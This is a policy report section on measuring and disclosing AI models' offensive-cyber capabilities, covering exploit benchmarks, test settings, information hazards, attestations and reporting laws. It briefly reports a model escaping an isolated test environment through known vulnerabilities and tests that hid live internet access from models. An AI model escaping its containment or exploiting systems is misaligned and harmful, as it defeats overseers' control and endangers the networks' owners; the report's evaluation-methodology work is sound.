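Estimating how often the model succeeds takes many more targets. Suppose evaluators want a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points around a rate near 50%. If the correlation between runs on the same target is 0.6, they need about 96 targets when they attack each one once, or about 62 when they attack each one ten times. With fewer than 58 targets, no number of runs would give that precision.

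A claim of safety also needs many targets. If a model fails against all of ten targets, however often it tries, it might still break into up to about 31% of similar targets, at 95% confidence. If it fails against all of 60 targets, the limit falls to about 6%. A developer with only ten targets can report that the model failed against all of them, but should not conclude that it would rarely succeed elsewhere.

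### These targets, or targets like them?

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a score might mean: "benchmark accuracy", performance on the items in the test, and "generalized accuracy", performance on all the similar items that could have been in it.

In the example of ten targets with ten runs each, the 95% interval is about 44% to 56% if the evaluators only want to know how the model does against those ten targets. For the wider class of similar targets, it is 25% to 75%, because ten other targets might have been easier or harder. Treating the 100 runs as independent gives 40% to 60%, which is too wide for the ten targets and far too narrow for the wider class.

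Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three question benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore be right that its new model beat the old one on a test, but still lack good evidence that the new model is better at that kind of task.

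The statistical models that Keller and colleagues recommend also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about logical arguments. Their results on the table problems were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions.

The report on a cyber test should give the results for each target, with code names if necessary, as well as the average. Suppose an AI succeeds in half its attacks on 20 companies' networks. If it always succeeds against the same ten, those companies have a weakness that they can look for and fix, and the others may be reasonably safe from this AI. If it succeeds half the time against every network, an attacker who can keep trying will soon get into any of the 20.

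These methods assume that the test items resemble the wider class. If evaluators picked their targets for convenience, a statistical model can't correct for that.

### Choosing the targets

To draw conclusions about a wider class of targets, evaluators have to define the class first, for example as "companies with fewer than 100 employees" or "open-source programs with a vulnerability published this year". They can then list its members and choose some at random. The report should describe the list, the selection method and any exclusions.

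A large benchmark can still cover little software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) includes 898 vulnerabilities, of which 185 come from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Together they make up 42% of the benchmark, and the other 520 vulnerabilities come from 161 projects. Vulnerabilities in the same program share much of its code and many of its protections, so they form clusters too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark also has no targets on Windows, iOS or Android.

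The choice of software can even determine which model comes out on top:

| Vulnerabilities exploited | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520) | 107 | 71 |
| V8 (185) | 38 | 27 |
| Linux kernel (193) | 12 | 22 |
| Total (898) | 157 | 120 |

Mythos Preview did better overall, but an evaluator who had tested only the kernel would have ranked GPT-5.5 first. Mythos Preview exploited 56 targets that no other model exploited, and GPT-5.5 exploited 26 such targets. A defender who worries about attackers with access to several models should look at how many targets the models exploited between them, as well as the best single score.

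Some of the failures in ExploitGym were unavoidable. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's creators think only 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities let an attacker run code. Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the full set, which is about 27% of the exploitable vulnerabilities if the true share is 65%. ExploitBench contains only bugs known or strongly suspected to be exploitable, so percentages from the two benchmarks are not comparable, even before considering the targets' settings.

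### Protections on or off

Modern software has built-in protections that make bugs harder to exploit. For example, many programs place their code and data at unpredictable locations in memory, and V8 runs web pages' code in a sandbox. Wang and colleagues switched such protections off for ExploitGym's main results. They then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on:

| Model | Successes with protections off | Still successful with protections on |
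|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models combined | 38 | 0 |

The protections stopped most of every model's attacks, but they stopped a larger share of the weaker models' attacks. Mythos Preview had about three times as many successes as GPT-5.4 with protections off and 15 times as many with them on. Testing without protections therefore made all the models look more dangerous and understated the lead of the best one. The numbers in the second column may be slightly too low because the team did not retry tasks a model had failed the first time.

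Testing with protections off makes sense because four of the seven models would otherwise have scored zero, and the test could not have shown whether they were improving. Some real systems also lack these protections. But a headline such as "AI exploits 157 real vulnerabilities" should state that protections were off, and ideally include the 45 as well.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) kept V8's protections on, and Mythos Preview was able to run its own code by exploiting 18 of the 41 bugs (44%). In ExploitGym, also with protections on, it did so with 17 of the 185 V8 bugs (9%).

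The same model did almost five times as well on ExploitBench as on ExploitGym, against the same engine and with protections on in both. This is partly because ExploitBench selected exploitable bugs. It also gives the AI the code change that fixed each bug, which ExploitGym withholds by default. Cheng and colleagues report that models had three attempts at each ExploitBench bug, whereas ExploitGym allowed one. Evaluators can't make two scores comparable just by matching the protections.

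Developers do not always say which setting they used. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that ExploitGym can run with protections on or off, but its written account of the model's results does not specify which applied. A short phrase stating the setting would have let readers know how to compare the results with the two columns above.

### Patches, defenders and networks

Attackers often succeed because nobody has installed a security update or corrected a bad setting. Outside partners who tested an early version of Mythos Preview found it very good at escaping an isolated test environment through known vulnerabilities and configuration errors. In a properly configured environment with modern patches, it found no new exploits. Someone who read only that an AI "can escape its sandbox" would not know that the result depended on the sandbox's patches and settings.

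Reports should therefore give the exact version of the target and the date of its latest security update, and evaluators need to preserve that version. Lee and Brumley identified software components that might introduce changes and pinned each one to the version available on the day of the original experiment. If they had used the latest components each time, an exploit that worked in the first test might have failed in a repeat.

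The outside partners also tested Mythos Preview on cyber ranges with no active defences, little security monitoring and slow responses. Anthropic rightly limited its conclusion to these conditions, writing that the model could attack "at least small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture". Anyone who repeats the finding should keep the phrase "weak security posture", because it describes a condition of the test.

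Evaluators also have to control what the AI can reach. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes tests in 2026 in which the prompt presented an environment with live internet access as an offline simulation. Evaluators should therefore check the connections themselves before each test and report what they find.

The table lists the settings that a report on offensive uplift should state.

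| Setting | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Software | Exact version, latest security update, and any difference from what ordinary users have |
| Protections | Which ones were on and off, with separate results if the evaluators tried both |
| Defenders | Whether people or automatic tools were watching, and what they could do in response |
| Network access | What the AI could reach, and how the evaluators checked |
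| Containment | The limits on the AI's actions, and whether it crossed any of them |
| Reset | What the evaluators restored between runs, including files, accounts and security alerts |
| Dates | When each run took place, and whether the target updated itself during the test |

### When the security product changes during the test

The last two rows matter most when the target is a commercial security product. Endpoint products run on individual computers, where they look for suspicious activity and block it. A 2025 report said that AI-written malicious code got past one vendor's endpoint product about 8% of the time. Before acting on that number, a policymaker would need to know:

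- the product's version and settings, and whether they matched those of a typical customer
- what counted as getting past the product, since a product may raise an alert without blocking anything
- how the same code did against other vendors' products
- how often comparable human-written code got past the same product.

Without the last item, the 8% could represent a large uplift or none. Endpoint products miss many attacks by people. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a study of eleven products in four attack scenarios, in which most products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks. That study tested whole attacks, so its results are not directly comparable with the 8%, but they are a reason not to assume that human-written code almost always fails.

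Prinos and Brush's experiments show that the same product's results can change within days. They built a small company network of eight computers and protected it with Microsoft Defender XDR. They then attacked it repeatedly with NodeZero, an automated tool for testing network security that their employer, Horizon3.ai, sells. On 18 May 2026, Defender's automatic response system recorded 111 blocks in a baseline test. Two days later, with the same network and settings, it recorded 991.

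Prinos and Brush attribute the change to the product's automatic component, whose workings the vendor doesn't disclose. Some of the increase may have come from their own earlier tests. Old alerts had accumulated, and the product treats a computer with many alerts as high-risk and intervenes more readily. After the researchers began clearing alerts between experiments, the next two baseline tests recorded 2 and 71 blocks, which were much lower but still varied widely. A single attack can also cause many blocks, so 991 blocks does not mean the product stopped nine times as many attacks.

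This was one product in one laboratory, and other products may be more stable. But if researchers had tested human-written code on 18 May and AI-written code on 20 May, the AI-written code might have looked much easier to stop simply because the product had changed. Evaluators can guard against this by testing both kinds of code in random order over the same period. They can also repeat one unchanged attack throughout the test and check whether its results drift, which would show that the product had changed.

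A full reset has to remove both the attacker's gains and the security product's record of previous attacks, so resetting only the computers is not enough. In Prinos and Brush's early trials, the product reacted to old alerts by isolating machines and restricting user accounts, and several later tests produced almost no results. An evaluator who missed this would have underestimated the attacker. RAND's retest had the opposite problem, because one model benefited from another's earlier progress.

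Any similar report should also state which account the attacker started from and whether cloud-based protection was on. Of the attacker's user accounts, the product in this experiment restricted almost exclusively the one used to first enter the system, so the choice of starting account could have affected the results. The researchers had also switched off the product's cloud-based protection because Microsoft can change it at any time, which made the test easier to control but less like an ordinary customer's system.

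### What testers of security products already disclose

Testers of antivirus and endpoint products have dealt with similar problems for years. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body of security vendors and testers, has a standard for conducting and reporting such tests. Testers who follow it share a plan beforehand that covers matters such as sample selection, product configuration and funding. Vendors can comment on the plan and the results. The standard mostly concerns openness and fairness, and leaves the choice of attacks and scoring to the tester.

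MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the ATT&CK Evaluations, in which its staff imitate known hacking groups and record what each vendor's product detects. Vendors may adjust their products during the evaluation and try again. MITRE labels the detections that followed a configuration change, so readers can separate them from the original results. But according to Prinos and Brush, the public results omit which policy changes vendors made to improve their scores. Customers therefore can't tell whether they could use the same settings without, for example, blocking legitimate software.

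Tests of offensive AI could adopt MITRE's labels with little effort. If a product stops 60 of 100 AI-written samples with its default settings and 85 after the vendor adjusts it, the report should give both numbers and describe the adjustment. The 60 applies to customers who never change the settings, and the 85 shows what a defender could achieve by changing them. The evaluators should also rerun the human-written samples on the adjusted product, because comparing them with the AI-written samples would otherwise mix two configurations.

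Publishing the class of targets and the method of selection before the test would also help, because readers could be more confident that the developer didn't choose targets to suit the conclusion. In a product test, the vendor wants its product to do well, but an AI developer's interests are less predictable. It might prefer weak targets when it wants to show a model's skill and strong ones when it wants to show that the model is safe.

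AMTSO's practice of letting vendors comment would also be useful. If a developer reports that its AI defeated a security product, the vendor is well placed to notice that someone switched off an important feature or used an old version. But a vendor that knows about a test may tune its product to do well in it. Evaluators can limit this by saving a copy of the product and its settings before they notify the vendor, although that won't preserve any part that runs on the vendor's servers.

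## How can a result be checked when its details are too dangerous to publish?

Details such as the prompts, attack code and target names would let a vendor or another laboratory repeat an offensive test, but may also help an attacker. Researchers call this an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information. An attention hazard is the related risk of alerting attackers to a possibility they had overlooked. But if evaluators withhold everything that might be hazardous, readers have to take the result on trust.

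### Most of what readers need is safe to publish

| Detail | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Numbers of targets, runs, successes and false successes, with intervals | Publish |
| Model version, safeguards, budget and cost | Publish |
| Baselines, and the skills of any participants | Publish |
| An example task | Publish with the hazardous parts removed |
| Names of vulnerable targets | Publish after the developers have fixed them |
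| Prompts, scaffold code and transcripts | Describe in public, and show in full to an outside checker |
| Working exploits for unfixed vulnerabilities, and ways round safeguards | Withhold, and show to as few people as possible |

The sample disclosure for Model Z had 14 items. A cautious developer could publish 13 of them unchanged and replace the 14th, the full prompt, with a description, as Fang and colleagues did for their GPT-4 agent. Readers would still have the success rates, the budget, the comparison with a standard scanner and the number of false successes.

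Publishing even plain numbers carries some attention hazard, since a low cost per successful attack might tempt criminals. But once a model is public, criminals can find out the cost by trying the model, while most officials and customers can't run hundreds of tests themselves.

Evaluators also keep test material secret so that it doesn't end up in models' training data. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", according to a summary by UK AISI, and would withhold sensitive cyber datasets partly for this reason and partly to prevent misuse. Reports should specify which reason applies, because it affects who can see the material. Evaluators can show an ordinary test question to any researcher who promises not to leak it, but very few people need to see a working exploit.

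Code can be unsafe to release even if it contains no attack. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) scanned 1,388 artifacts from the four leading security conferences and found 132,431 possible weaknesses. Of the findings they reviewed, 44.8% were relevant to security. One artifact can have many findings, and most weaknesses matter only in certain uses, so this figure is not the share of artifacts that were dangerous.

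The main risk is to people who reuse the code. For example, a research script that is safe with honest users might let a visitor take over the server if somebody builds it into a public website. The committees that award artifact badges check whether code works but don't look for such weaknesses. Evaluators who release test software should therefore scan it first and state the setting in which it is safe to run.

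### What an attestation should cover

*STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a developer withhold a hazardous detail only if the model report includes an attestation from an independent party that has seen it, such as a government AI security institute. The standard marks the criteria where this is most likely to be necessary. Developers may do the same for other details if they reasonably believe publishing them would be against the public interest.

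The wording of the statement matters a great deal. Consider two invented attestations for the same cyber test:

- "We have seen the prompts and consider them appropriate."
- "We read all 40 prompts on 3 November and found no hints about the solutions. We reran ten successful attacks, chosen at random, on repaired software, and all ten failed as they should. We did not have access to the transcripts."

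The first shows little more than that the prompts exist. The second lets readers discount two common errors and shows them something that nobody outside the company has checked. A useful attestation names the checkers and states their relevant expertise, what they saw, what they did with it, and any disagreement with the developer's account.

### Public, trusted and private tiers

A detail may be too sensitive for the public but useful to other experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers, with 11 in the public tier.

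| Tier | Who receives the information | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, details of elicitation |
| 3 | The developer, the evaluator and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities of a model, training data, private test sets |

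The tiers are for biological tests and need some changes for cyber offence. A software vulnerability usually stops being dangerous once people have installed the fix, so much of the secret material can become public later. The Forum allows for this by suggesting that developers share a model's vulnerabilities more widely after fixing them, or after a set time such as 12 months.

Two of the Forum's defaults seem too strict for claims about uplift. The Forum places elicitation details in the second tier, although many of the experts it consulted wanted them in the first. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation or general principles such as tool use. For a cyber test, readers also need to know the kind of scaffold and the token budget, because either can change the score severalfold.

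The Forum would also keep the detailed methods of uplift studies private or share them only within trusted networks. That would make these studies, the only tests that measure uplift directly, the hardest for outsiders to check. Hong and colleagues published the design, statistical plan and results of their laboratory trial, which used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Their trial suggests that researchers can publish most of their methods if they choose the tasks carefully.

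For eight of the 18 items, the right tier can depend on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall risk level. If the developer claims that the model lacks a capability, some experts want more openness than usual. This makes sense because a report that the model failed gives attackers less to copy, and because a single confirmed success can show that a model has a capability, while showing that it lacks one takes more evidence.

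A developer that can withhold dangerous details could use that freedom to hide an embarrassing result. It can reduce suspicion that it is doing so by deciding before the test what it will publish under each outcome and giving that plan to the party that will write the attestation.

### Who checks, and on whose terms?

An attestation is worth little if the developer controls the person who writes it. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, has a standard called AEF-1 for independent assessments. SecureBio has published the principles by which it applies the standard:

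- **Access.** It requests versions of the model close to the one customers will receive, and versions without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it tested and whether its access was insufficient.
- **Money.** It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test, but never accepts funding that depends on the result. It discloses whether it received any.
- **Control.** It chooses the methods and writes its own public report.
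- **Redaction.** Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information. They can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

SecureBio keeps some test questions from everyone outside the organisation and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the questions it shares. If a model scored 80% on the shared questions and 55% on equally difficult hidden ones, the developer might have trained it on the shared ones. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't improve the model on particular questions.

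When it is appropriate to publish results, SecureBio releases its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that the company can't quote SecureBio out of context. The right to publish is especially important when details are secret, because readers can't check a quotation against the evidence.

To decide what is too hazardous to publish, SecureBio uses an existing list of topics that models should refuse to discuss, consults people in academia, civil society and government, or does both. A cyber evaluator would need an equivalent process, and the company whose product is being tested shouldn't make the decision alone.

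### Records that nobody can quietly change

Outside evaluators usually can't watch every run. Keita and Homan want computer science conferences to require a record that ties the published numbers to an actual experiment and that the researchers can't later alter or deny. They call this property experiment nonrepudiation.

It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and even a one-character change to the file produces a different code. The procedure has four steps:

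1. An observer program runs alongside the experiment without changing it or reading the data.
2. It records hashes of the code, settings and output, together with the scores and the activity of the hardware.
3. A service that the researchers don't control adds a digital signature.
4. Anyone can use a public key to check that the record still matches the signature.

Keita and Homan express the security of this arrangement as an upper limit:

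chance that an altered record passes the check ≤ chance of forging the signature + chance of finding two records with the same hash

Both chances are practically zero with current methods. Keita and Homan have built a working version, K-Veritas, mainly for machine-learning experiments, but they think the approach also suits tests of AI agents. It could help with dangerous-capability tests because a developer could show that a score came from a real run without handing over the prompts or the targets.

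The observer also logs failed and interrupted runs, so a developer can't record 20 runs and present the best as the only one. But it can't detect runs made while it is off, so a developer could practise in private and switch it on only when expecting a good result. Signing the record also doesn't correct flaws in the test. If the scoring reports false successes, as in the benchmark that Chen examined, the signed record will still contain them.

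Evaluators could adopt a simpler version immediately by publishing a hash of the full, secret report when they publish their results. Once the vulnerabilities are fixed, they could release the report, and anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that the text had not changed.

Secure hardware is another way to check results. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes "attestable audits", in which a benchmark runs inside a protected part of a processor. Outsiders can then verify that a particular model was tested under the stated conditions and that nobody modified the results. This method should be easier to use for a question benchmark than for a cyber range, where much of the activity happens on other machines.

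### Proving a result without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets people verify that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues used one in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) to support a claim about a future attack. The team, mostly from Google, estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits (its basic components) could break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin. That is nearly 20 times fewer qubits than an earlier estimate.

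In the past, Google's researchers would have published the quantum circuit, the exact sequence of operations. This time they considered the circuit too useful to attackers, because replacing the vulnerable cryptography will take years. They still wanted to publish the estimate so that people would not delay replacing that cryptography, and they worried that an unsupported number could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

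The researchers wrote a program that checks whether a secret circuit performs the most demanding step of the attack correctly on 9,000 random inputs. The program generates those inputs from the circuit itself, which makes it hard to pick easy ones. The published proof shows that a circuit of the stated size passed. It doesn't cover the whole estimate, which also depends on assumptions about future hardware.

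The proof's reliability depended on the software behind it. About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that it had used bugs in Google's program to forge a proof of a better result than Google's. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims.

Evaluators could in principle use the same technique to prove that they have a working exploit for a particular program. This would show that the exploit exists, but not whether an AI wrote it, how many attempts it took or how much people helped. Proving those things would mean running the model inside the proof, which still takes far too much computation for large language models.

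### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The largest test of these ideas so far began in November, when people speculated for two weeks that an AI had broken widely used encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of newer standards that should withstand quantum computers. One paper described a new quantum attack, but it would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The other three supported the security of lattice-based systems. Because the papers were public, outside cryptographers could quickly assess the threat.

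Two days later, US agencies separately warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards.

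On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Whitehouse confirmed it was unrelated to the lattice papers but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack required a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

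Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

| Question | What the public knew by 5 December |
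|---|---|
| Is the discovery real? | Yes, according to the NCSC |
| Does it affect systems in use? | Yes, some of them, but not the newer US standards |
| Which algorithms are weak? | Unknown |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Unknown |
| What would an attack cost? | Unknown, though officials saw no immediate threat |
| Did the two companies find the same weaknesses? | Unknown |
| How much did the AI contribute? | Unknown |
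| How did the NCSC check the discovery? | Unknown; it learned of it from its US partner through classified channels |

The NCSC's confirmation is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, because the agency has the expertise to judge and doesn't sell AI models. The evidence would be stronger if the NCSC had said whether its own cryptographers checked the work or it relied on the NSA's assessment. Whitehouse referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA, so the confirmation covers the mathematics but not AI's role in the discovery.

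A claim about offensive uplift would depend on the models' role, but the joint statement doesn't separate the models' work from the researchers' or compare the result with what the same experts could have done using older models. The companies could probably have given the number of attempts and described the human help without guiding an attacker to the weakness. They could also have published a hash of the full findings, so that people could check the findings against it if they ever become public.

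The missing details mattered less for deciding whether to move to the newer standards, as the agencies wanted people to do. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite gave three possible explanations for the warnings: a new attack that ordinary computers could run, a more efficient quantum attack, or better error correction for quantum computers. No public evidence favoured any of them at the time, but all three would be reasons to move. The companies' later description of weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" makes the third unlikely and leaves the first two possible.

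The differences matter for decisions about timing. An efficient attack on ordinary computers would be much more urgent than one that needs a machine nobody has built. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. Both dates may be sensible for the systems concerned, but an outsider with only the public facts can't tell which to follow.

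*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how partial disclosure led to a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Full publication might have been much worse, because organisations need years to replace cryptography. The agencies and companies could still have avoided some of the confusion by issuing one statement at the start that covered what they had confirmed and what they were withholding.

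### Can outside checkers be independent enough?

Critics object that developers often pay the evaluators and always decide who gets access to an unreleased model. SecureBio's funding rules address the obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still soften its criticism in the hope of being invited back. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the founding members. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry because the Forum is the developers' own association. People from outside the industry should therefore help decide who receives the money.

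Pooled funding doesn't solve the problem of access, but evaluators can make that problem more visible by publishing what they requested and what the developer refused. Readers would then learn of gaps such as the missing reasoning summaries in AISI's tests of Astra.

The purpose of an assessment also affects how much independence it needs. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists three benefits of third-party work: confirming a developer's claims, adding independence and supplying expertise. A specialist who only supplies expertise can work under the developer's direction, but someone who attests to secret evidence can't, because readers rely on that person's judgement in place of their own.

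Short testing windows are harder to defend because time pressure makes mistakes more likely. SecureBio, for example, had 18 days to assess GPT-6.2 Astra. The best response is for the evaluator to attest to less. In a few days, it can check whether the prompts contain hints and rerun some successes on repaired software, but it can't run a new trial with human participants. It can also continue its assessment after release and publish corrections, as SecureBio promises to do.

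Companies may also cite safety to avoid scrutiny. *STREAM* notes that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars and that Merck obscured data about the heart risks of its drug Vioxx for five years. An AI developer would have a more respectable reason for secrecy than either company, which makes misuse of that reason harder to spot.

Government involvement is only a partial solution. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may want to keep a weakness secret even when the public would benefit from knowing about it. To make secrecy easier to challenge, developers could list each withheld item with the reason for withholding it, the name of the outside party that has seen it, and a date for reconsidering publication. That date might be a few months away for a software vulnerability, or years away for a weakness in widely used cryptography.

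## Should the requirements be mandatory, and who could enforce them?

The European Union and California already require large AI developers to report on their risk evaluations, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The EU requires far more detail than either state, but most of it goes to a regulator and stays confidential.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply, and companies may choose another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will presume a company following the Code complies with the Act, but according to the Code itself, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

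Every company that follows the Code's safety and security chapter has to assess four risks, including cyber offence. The definition of that risk includes lowering the barriers to entry for attackers, which is a form of uplift. When the model goes on the market, the developer must give the EU's AI Office a report that includes:

- all evaluation results relevant to the risk, with the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation
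- comparisons between model versions and test settings, and with human baselines "where applicable"
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had
- the reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

The random samples are valuable because the developer can't choose flattering ones, but five is a small number. If 10% of the runs contain a scoring error, five samples have only a 41% chance of including one, compared with 96% for 30 samples. The AI Office may ask for more.

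The Code also requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but it lists statistical power, blinding and inspecting transcripts only as examples of how to show them. Human uplift studies are only one possible method. A developer could probably comply without a human comparison or a negative control. The public gets a summary at most, and the developer may remove commercially sensitive information from it.

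California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The current text of New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). These duties follow California's, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

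| | EU, under the Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on evaluations | Detailed methods and results | Summaries of assessments and results, and the extent of outside involvement | The same |
| Main recipient | AI Office | Public | Public |
| Left to the developer | Choice of tests, baselines and risk levels | Thresholds, methods and amount of detail | The same |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

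A few sentences in a model report could satisfy either state's law. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A developer therefore might not have to report a trial that found its model doubled novices' success at hacking.

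An earlier, stricter New York State Senate bill would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to hire an independent auditor every year. The current law's transparency section contains neither requirement. The bill would also have set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The final law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that announced "no uplift" after a trial too small to detect a doubling might break this rule. But the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and a court will have to decide how far that exemption goes. Developers must also describe and justify any redactions, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

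The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Reports tied to a model's release would miss this internal use. The requirement may become more important, since the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 came from unreleased models.

### The case for compulsion

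Developers could have voluntarily disclosed more, but mostly didn't. In the 2025 audit, even the best-reported benchmark met only 11 of STREAM's 23 criteria, including those it met only partly.

Competition helps to explain this. If Model Y's developer runs negative controls, its advertised success rate falls from 60% to 40%, while a rival that skips them can still advertise 60%. A developer that wants to show its model is safe is tempted instead to leave out the stronger scaffold that would have raised the score. A rule that applies to every developer removes the disadvantage of disclosing first.

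*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds that mandatory reporting could deter companies from speeding up development at the expense of safety. It also proposes an incentive that needs no law, in which developers receive safety information from others only if they share their own. That might encourage companies to exchange information, but the public might not see any of it.

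After their trial with lower-skilled attackers, Aguirre and colleagues recommended that regulators require developers to report the potential uplift from their models. The recommendation is sound, but the rule would need to define uplift, because otherwise a developer could report a CTF score as uplift. Aguirre and colleagues also want researchers to standardise uplift benchmarks for cyber offence, which would make the reports easier to compare.

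A rule could require developers to report uplift without requiring them to run a trial. A developer could give its best estimate and the basis for it, or state that it has not measured uplift. The second answer would also be useful, because readers would know that phrases such as "no material uplift" were not based on measurement.

### What happened in medicine

Medical researchers have tried both voluntary and compulsory reporting rules, and other researchers have measured the results.

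CONSORT, the checklist for reporting randomised trials, dates from 1996. Journals that endorse it ask researchers to follow it. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations of its effects in a Cochrane review covering more than 16,000 trials. Researchers who follow the checklist report how they kept the staff enrolling participants from knowing which group the next participant would join. In endorsing journals, 45% of trials described this adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Some of the gap may exist because more careful journals are more likely to endorse a checklist.

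In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began refusing papers on clinical trials that researchers had not publicly registered. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October of that year.

A legal duty with weak enforcement worked less well. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report, and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but at that point it had not fined any.

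Registration may also have changed trial results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later, after registration had become normal. Registration makes it harder to switch outcomes, but other things changed over the same period, so it may explain only part of the fall.

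The journals' rule probably worked so quickly because researchers wanted to publish and the journals could refuse them. Under the law, sponsors could finish a trial, move on and ignore a deadline. Reporting rules for AI would therefore have more effect if developers had to meet them before getting something they want, such as a sale, a publication or a regulator's acceptance of their evidence.

### Levers that need no new law

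**Conferences and journals** can refuse papers. USENIX Security already refuses papers over unshared artifacts, and it could also require papers to report the baseline, the number of attempts and the model version. But conferences and journals can't enforce requirements on model reports, since developers publish those themselves.

**Government buyers** can write disclosure requirements into contracts. An agency buying an AI tool to test its networks could require the vendor to disclose the tool's false-success rate and show what conventional tools find on the same targets. The agency can check both before paying. But a company with no government customers can ignore the requirement, and an agency that badly wants a particular model may waive it.

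**Agencies that use evaluation results as evidence** can refuse to rely on results that lack certain disclosures. For example, a cybersecurity agency could announce that it will not cite an uplift figure in its guidance unless the source states the baseline, the target's settings, the number of attempts and who paid for the evaluation. It could add other disclosures from voluntary guidance such as NIST AI 800-2.

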